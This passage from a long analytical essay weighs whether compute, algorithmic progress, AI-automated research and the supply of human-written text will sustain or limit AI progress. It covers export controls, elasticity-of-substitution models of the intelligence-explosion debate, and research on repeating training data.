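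If reinforcement learning is the main cause of the fast period, that period should end even without a chip shortage. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50%, compute for reinforcement learning grows 50 times as much as the total during the change, but afterwards the two can only grow at about the same rate. The returns to this shift are also uncertain. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Progress turned out to be about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

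Delayed effects are a weaker explanation. In the formula, new compute improves models immediately, while in reality companies need time to install chips and train on them. But growth in chip sales had already dropped by 2024, so with a delay of one or two years, the effect should have begun to show by late 2026. It could still come later, because the stock of chips responds to a slowdown more gradually than sales do.

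Better methods could account for the rest. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR attributes most of the remaining pace to AI's contribution to research.

Whatever its cause, the faster growth has changed which milestones a slowdown could affect. If a month is 160 working hours, AI needs fewer than three more doublings to go from 27-hour tasks to month-long ones. It would get there in autumn 2027 at the recent rate, or about May 2028 at the old one. Both dates are before OpenAI's projected slowdown or around when it begins, so a date of 2033 now looks much too late. A slowdown in 2028 would instead delay AI's ability to complete tasks that take people a year or more.

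### Gains that appear only at large scale

In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress because researchers can run fewer experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found signs of a second link between compute and algorithmic progress. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made language-model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

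The researchers took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. The components included the normalisation method (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range) and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters). Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older kind of network, but a direct comparison gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because the gains overlapped. Even after allowing for inventions they couldn't test, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

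The next experiments varied the amount of compute, using networks with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters. One was a "retro" Transformer, with four components changed back to their early versions. As compute increased, the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro version stayed about the same, but its advantage over the LSTM grew. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to much larger models and estimated that the advantage over the LSTM was about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels. Multiplying the 2023 figure by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and by only about 2.6 for everything else gives a total of roughly 3,360.

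The rise from 77 to 352 required only larger training runs, with no new invention after 2017. Comparing each year's Transformer with an LSTM therefore shows steady algorithmic progress, but comparing it with an early Transformer shows very little. Slower growth in compute would reduce the benefit of existing methods as well as slow the search for new ones, so progress could slow more than the formula predicts.

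In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the efficiency gains largely to many small improvements that add up, "rather than a small number of breakthroughs like the transformer". If those improvements work equally well at any scale, a compute slowdown would not reduce their benefits. Gundlach and colleagues tested their explanation directly, which is a point in its favour, but they used tiny networks and left out better selection of training data because the estimates were too uncertain. Their account also ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it can't explain the speed-up that came with reasoning models. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how far the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale.

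### Whether compute still predicts performance

The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that compute is a reliable guide to capability. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) questions laws that single out models by the compute used to train them, and asks whether bigger is always better. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

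Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B with fewer parameters and less compute. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7×10^23 FLOP. Falcon's developers used only 3.5 trillion tokens, but because the model has 180 billion parameters, training it took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, roughly five times as much.

Results like this are examples of rising algorithmic efficiency. They are consistent with the formula, which includes efficiency as A. The Llama and Qwen results suggest that compute can be a good predictor within a family of models that share the same methods, even if it is a poor one across different years and developers.

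Hooker has a stronger point about what scaling laws measure. As Dubach (2026) explains in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, they reliably predict only pretraining error, which doesn't translate simply into performance on actual tasks. Reinforcement learning has since widened the gap between the two. A forecast that holds γ at 0.45 until 2030 assumes that a relationship measured on two model families from 2024 will still hold after further changes of this kind.

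### Chinese developers under export controls

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, creating a natural experiment in how scarce compute affects AI developers. If compute largely determines capability, Chinese developers should fall behind. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so researchers often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of any such lag. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open models, and nine of the ten since January 2025 are Chinese.

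*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a given date a public closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On their release dates, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so there is no sign that Chinese models are falling further behind.

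Other measurements give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind on METR's tasks but finds that they are improving faster. Their time horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so comparisons over several years also depend on the choice of tests.

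A gap of a few months can reflect a large difference in compute because the field grows so fast, so a short gap does not prove that chips hardly matter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's effective compute would be 3.6 months behind, one with a third would be less than six months behind, and one with a tenth would be a year behind. Kimi's 93-day lag would correspond to a little over half the leader's effective compute.

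The size of the difference in physical compute is unclear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took roughly a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. With equally good methods, a developer at that disadvantage would be two years behind, and all the measured gaps are much shorter. But Moonshot may have used far more compute than DeepSeek, and Chinese companies can also use domestic chips, older stock or data centres abroad. Access to chips isn't enough to keep up with the leading models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, although export controls don't restrict Amazon at home.

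Followers can also save compute by learning from leaders. Most of the computing behind a model such as Olmo 3 goes into development, including experiments that fail. A company that reads about a successful method, or just sees from a rival's product that an approach works, can skip many of those failed experiments. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers, including its reasoning where that is visible, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This can replace a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model may need many attempts to find one good solution.

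Both kinds of learning help a developer catch up much more than they help it get ahead. The small gap may therefore show that followers need little compute, but it doesn't show how fast anyone could advance the frontier with few chips. If a shortage also slowed the leaders, followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. If a developer with few chips repeatedly reached new capabilities first, that would be better evidence against the importance of compute.

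Unreleased models add further uncertainty. Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leading company releases a model three months after finishing it, and Moonshot releases its own immediately, the actual gap is six months when the public gap is three. The public gap can also shrink without any relative progress by Chinese developers if American companies wait longer to release their best models.

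## Whether AI research done by AI gets round a compute shortage

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of a slowdown assumes that AI systems doing research can't make up for scarce compute. If they can, a chip shortage might delay progress very little, because developers could find better methods with the hardware they already have. AI is rapidly adding to the supply of research labour. The disagreement is about how much that labour can discover without more chips.

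### Why researchers need compute

Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a new training method will work, so they usually train one model with it and one without it, then compare the two. One comparison is seldom enough, because improvements overlap, as Gundlach's team found, and some work better at one scale than another. Researchers trained more than 400 models to derive the Chinchilla scaling law.

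Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. According to press reports of documents shown to investors, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. The reports also listed $1 billion of research compute, an accounting figure that Epoch AI took to mean about $2 billion of actual spending. The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the same period cost only about $500 million, even though the largest, GPT-4.5, occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for three months or more. The other $4.5 billion, about two-thirds of OpenAI's whole compute bill, paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released.

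The pattern also appears in much smaller companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports, from the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat lower than their share of the spending. The OpenAI figures are also two years old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and it may divide a budget of that size differently.

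AI systems that do research need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. The first requirement looks easier to meet. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day of research takes an AI system about 500,000 tokens. If AI matched the best human researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. But the AI workforce would use all the chips that serve OpenAI's customers, and it would have no more compute for experiments than the present staff.

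### How far labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It appears in a standard formula for output from two inputs:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is research output here, not the time horizon as in the previous formula. L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, a shortage of one limits how much output rises when the other increases.

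Suppose a is 0.5 and K stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). Ten times the labour then gives about 1.8 times the output, and unlimited labour only doubles it. At σ = 1, output is the square root of L, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output, and output can grow without limit as labour increases. The table adds two more values of σ and a 10,000-fold increase in labour, roughly the step from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones.

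| σ | Output with 2× labour | With 10× | With 10,000× | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

Doubling the labour produces nearly the same result in every row. A company that has used AI to double its research labour can therefore learn little from this about what a workforce of millions would achieve.

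A ceiling can also be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought uses the value in the second row (ρ = −0.2), at which unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold. A few months at that pace would bring years of ordinary progress. Compute would eventually stop the acceleration, but only after very large changes.

More chips would raise the limit on output. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.5 and labour has already grown 100-fold, doubling labour again raises output by half a percent, while doubling compute almost doubles it. If σ is that low, a chip shortage would reduce output more when AI labour is abundant.

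### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. If companies minimise their costs, compute per researcher rises by σ percent for each 1% fall in the relative price of compute. On that assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which means labour could replace compute quite easily.

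Their other version counts compute in experiments instead of FLOP. An experiment may have to be close to the size of a leading model to reveal much about it, and leading models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore define the number of useful experiments as

E = x × research compute / training compute

where x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if people couldn't take the place of experiments. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers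 achieve nothing without more experiments.

Both results rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

The first estimate, for raw FLOP, has some historical support. Compute per researcher has risen by orders of magnitude. If σ for raw FLOP were far below 1, a shortage of people would have made most of the extra compute worthless long ago, and companies would have had little reason to keep buying it. This argument doesn't count against the second estimate, because the number of near-frontier experiments may hardly have changed.

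The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments must get larger as the leading models do. Gundlach's results suggest that some must, since a very small test would have undervalued the Transformer. But the Chinchilla law, which was fitted to much smaller models, correctly predicted that Chinchilla would beat Gopher.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a further argument for optimism, which is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the leading training run more powerful by the same proportion, which leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. Forethought's argument therefore holds for questions that researchers can answer with a model of fixed ability, such as whether a new grader works,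 but not for questions that they can answer only with the next, larger model. If AI systems became better at predicting large runs from small ones, x would rise, and researchers could answer more questions of both kinds with the same compute.

### When AI progress could feed on itself

Research labour grows differently when AI supplies it, because better software allows the same chips to run more or better AI researchers. The previous formula for algorithmic progress can show whether this feedback would make progress faster and faster. With research output Y in place of experimental compute, it becomes

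dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × Y^λ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and β is positive when ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when research effort rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

Suppose AI does all the research and compute for experiments doesn't limit it. If doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then Y is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

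In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, while the ranges for the other two fields start at 0.7 and 0.4, well below the threshold.

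Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates over the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

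Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field. This misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in the Transformer, which came from work on computer vision. They also estimated r using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.1. Weighting compute by its share of the research budget, about two-thirds, gives growth in total input of about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. This is close to the 0.95 in the previous section's formula and slightly below the threshold, but it also excludes research done outside the company.

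All these estimates also come from years in which compute grew quickly. Chan and colleagues note that some gains that look like better software may have needed more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so they may miss a good part of what research has achieved.

A fixed supply of compute makes the condition for self-reinforcing progress much stricter unless σ is above 1.

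| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r × labour's share of research spending above 1 |
| σ below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as methods improve |

Ho and Whitfill take σ = 1 as their baseline, with labour making up a third of spending, so r would have to exceed 3. All their central estimates of r are below 3, and only the very top of the range for language models is above it. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the last row implausible, since it would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

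These conditions describe the long run, and the equation becomes unreliable when research effort grows extremely fast. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress instantly, but some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and a training run can take three months or more.

### Where the feedback might weaken

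*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five inputs that could run short, of which compute for experiments is only one.

| Scarce input | How it could limit AI-driven research |
|---|---|
| Human labour | AI speeds up some research tasks but still needs people for others, such as judging ideas |
| Experimental compute | AI proposes more ideas than the company can test |
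| Inference compute | There are too few chips to run the AI researchers |
| Training compute | Better methods pay off only in larger training runs |
| Data | Models lack good examples of the skills they need to learn |

They illustrate the fourth with an extreme case in which capabilities equal min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capabilities only until A reaches T, and further discoveries then add nothing until the developer can do a larger training run. Gundlach's results suggest that real algorithms are partly limited in this way, but not that the limit is so abrupt.

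AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose training involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that step came to need no compute at all, the total would only halve. The burst of progress would end when the other step accounted for most of the compute. Some steps also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

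Cunningham and colleagues examine whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. Raising a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They assume that, in the long run, 15% more research effort produces that gain, which is the same as setting r to 1. The feedback would then sustain itself only if each one-point gain increased research effort by at least 15%.

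The best available figure for the actual effect comes from Anthropic. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, its models gained 16 points, and its engineers went from getting no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required engineers to become more than nine times as productive.

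Even 9% is probably too high. The engineers estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think these estimates are very likely too high. Labour is also only one input to research, so with σ = 1 and labour at a third of the cost, quadrupling labour productivity raises research output only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

But the average may hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI coders much more valuable than before, and that they now compete with experiments for the same chips.

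### What researchers say holds them back

In 2023 CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Lohn and Musser's forecast, released a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, who named talent and data more often than compute as limits on their work. The survey covered the field broadly, and a lack of skilled colleagues can easily matter more to a university group than to a company training one of the largest models.

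Two years later, interviews with 25 researchers gave a different impression. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, spoke to people at leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews and data in five. The earlier study asked about researchers' present work and this one about a future in which AI does the research, so the two don't show that opinion changed. Human labour should matter less in that future. One company researcher said that "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" would disappear once models could judge their own answers.

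The cost of using scarce chips to serve the public also came up in ten of the interviews. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' pay, so a company with an AI capable of doing research could earn more by keeping it for itself. A compute shortage could then slow the public release of new models while the company's own research sped up.

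Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. A few thought the hard part would be recognising the good ideas among many bad ones. Researchers call this ability taste. It matters especially when compute is scarce, because a company that can test only a few ideas needs to choose the right ones.

The interviews are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each one is. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, and how often they mentioned a limit doesn't show how severe it is. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while more of the academics expected major obstacles.

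### Evidence from 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

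This is consistent with compute limiting research, but also with a shortage of human attention, since people were still involved in most of the work. It doesn't rule out a high σ either. Doubling research labour would raise output by only 33% to 46% at any σ in the earlier table, and harder problems could offset a gain of that size, so the index would not show it.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because if ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires more and more research effort, and AI may now supply much of the increase. More frequent releases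 could also reflect faster engineering without faster improvement in the models. The October report deserves more weight where the two differ in emphasis, because it rests on a measured trend.

Anthropic's experience may be different, since METR attributes much of the company's recent speed-up to AI's contribution to research. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. But Anthropic's compute was also growing rapidly, so its faster progress doesn't show what research done by AI can achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

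The most direct evidence on that point comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), which tested how well AI chooses experiments. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The efficiency of AI models on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

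When compute is scarce, such a gain is worth more than an equal gain in labour, because it increases the research output from each unit of compute. In the example with σ at 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research output. If every experiment is 2.3 times as useful, that limit rises from 2 to 4.6 times the original output. At least on tasks of this kind, the result also contradicts what many researchers expected in 2025, that taste would remain difficult for AI. DeepMind's October report may have come too early to show much of the effect, because at the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, AI would have overtaken the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5 reached its score.

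Efficiency that doubles every three months grows 16-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the computing power of new chips. If AI could improve its use of experiments that fast at the scale of leading models, a chip shortage would slow research much less. Eight tasks are too few to show this, and choosing experiments better can save only so much compute. If one in ten of the experts' experiments was useful, an AI that ran only the useful ones would need a tenth of the compute. To save more, it would have to design smaller experiments whose results still held in a full-sized training run.

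## How much human-written text is left

A developer with enough chips still needs data to train on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text people have written and when a single training run would use all of it. The group, mostly researchers at Epoch AI, redid the estimate in 2024 and got a very different result.

### Counting the public web

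The researchers started with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. Samples from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, suggest that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

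Much of that text is of little use for training. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers removed duplicates from a web dataset, and models did best when half of the remaining text was also discarded. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of such text without much loss. They then multiplied the result by three to five, because developers can train on the same text several times.

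Using middle values, 20% of the text on the web is good, or about 100 trillion tokens, and repeating it in training makes it worth four times as much, or about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 version, gives an effective stock of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Most of this stock is the same text counted again, so the estimate depends heavily on how much a model learns from training on the same text a second or fifth time.

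In 2022 the group expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. It had counted only about 10 trillion tokens, because it assumed that good data was an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated collections, so the group raised its estimate fivefold. It multiplied the estimate by another two to five because of evidence that developers could reuse text. Its forecast of demand was about right, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, but the group had badly underestimated the supply. New findings about filtering or repetition could move the date again, earlier or later.

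### When demand meets the stock

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP needs D tokens, where

D = √(20C / 6)

Villalobos and colleagues combined this formula with the past growth of datasets, a factor of about 2.4 a year. They projected that a training run would need the whole stock in 2028, at about 5×10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

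GPT-6 Astra, with an estimated 9.4×10^26 FLOP in September 2026, is a more recent starting point. A compute-optimal run of that size needs about 56 trillion tokens. The table shows when compute-optimal runs would need all the text if training compute grows fourfold a year from that level.

| Effective stock of text | Run that needs all of it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3×10^27 FLOP | Mid-2027 |
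| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7×10^28 FLOP | Early 2029 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3×10^29 FLOP | Late 2030 |

Even a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only a little over three years.

Most developers train smaller models on more text than this, which brings the date forward. If they use k times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute takes √k times as much text, and the stock runs out at a k-th of the compute. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027, and a factor of 100 to 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 670 tokens per active parameter, has about 33 times the Chinchilla ratio. A run with that ratio and GPT-6 Astra's compute would take about 320 trillion tokens, slightly more than the central estimate of the stock. (The comparison is rough, because the Chinchilla ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.)

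OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its datasets, so outsiders don't know how close it is to using all the available human-written text. The largest models tend to be trained on fewer tokens per parameter because they are so expensive to train. Among open models, datasets have grown more slowly than the earlier trend. Epoch AI found in 2025 that datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 110 trillion by 2026, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion. One possible reason for the slowdown is that developers now use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

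Progress could continue for a while after developers reached the limit. They could keep training larger models on the same text, and Epoch AI estimates that the gains before levelling off could equal those from a hundredfold increase in computing power with model and data growing together. They could also train on images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, but thought this too little to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI was more hopeful in its 2024 forecast, which said that images, video and sound might triple the supply. It estimated that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP. Only the lower end of that range is below the 2×10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible. But the conversion counts an image, or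 a second of video, as about 30 tokens, and a language model may learn much less from them than from 30 tokens of good text.

### What repeated text is worth

An epoch is one complete pass through a dataset. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much further epochs help. In one comparison, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the declining value of repetition in a formula:

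D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R*, estimated at about 15, determines how quickly repeated text loses value. Four epochs are as useful as 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 epochs as 10.5 times as much, and 40 epochs as 14.9 times as much. More repetition cannot raise this above 16 times.

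In reality, too much repetition makes a model worse. It starts to memorise particular passages and becomes less accurate on new ones, which researchers call overfitting. The 2023 formula can't represent this. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a different one. They treat repeated tokens as fresh in the Chinchilla formula and then add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

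P × R × N/U

where P is a constant and N is the number of parameters. Repetition costs more when the model is large or the text is scarce. To test a fuller version, they used three formulas to decide how to spend 2×10^19 FLOP on 500 million unique tokens, and trained the recommended models. The Chinchilla formula recommended 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the 2023 formula 950 million and seven. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and only three epochs, and that model predicted new text best.

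Researchers disagree about whether repeating training data still works for very large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated tokens lose value faster as models grow. They extrapolate that four epochs (passes through the data) is the right number only for models of about 3 billion parameters. For a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of text, their formula implies that unlimited repetition would help only about as much as adding 10% more new text.

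Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, reached a more favourable result. They found that a token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.5 epochs, almost regardless of model size. Text repeated that often is worth about 3.3 times as much as text used once, near the lower end of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

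If the web holds 100 trillion tokens of good text, the effective stock is about 110 trillion tokens by Qin and colleagues' formula and 330 trillion by Chai and Xiong's. If compute grows fourfold each year, compute-optimal training runs would need the whole stock in autumn 2027 by the first estimate or in spring 2029 by the second.

Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. Chai and Xiong found that larger models tolerate fewer epochs if the amount of text stays the same, from about 15 epochs at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion. If the text grows along with the model, the best number of epochs barely changes. They also compared each run with measured single-epoch runs, while Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted formula, which can turn small errors in the loss into large errors in the value of a token. That makes Chai and Xiong's result somewhat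 more convincing, but all of these experiments were run at less than a hundredth of the scale of the largest models.

### Replacing text with compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which text is fixed and compute is unlimited. Its motivation is that web text grows about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, repeating the text more times or adding parameters eventually raised the loss. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual amount for the largest models. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which discourages memorisation. Loss then kept falling as the models grew, and the best single model did as well as standard training on 2.1 times as much text.

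They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raises this to 5.17 times. Ensembles take a lot of computing power to run, but a single small model trained on the output of eight others kept 83% of the improvement. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a larger gain, in which an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion.

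These gains take an enormous amount of compute. Kim and colleagues' five models took about 10^20 FLOP, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly 10,000 times what a model sized by the Chinchilla rule would need for one pass through 200 million tokens. No developer could do the same with the whole web. The method is more practical in specialised fields, where text is scarce compared with compute. In a test on mathematics, an ensemble of eight models that trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did slightly better than a single model trained on 73 billion.

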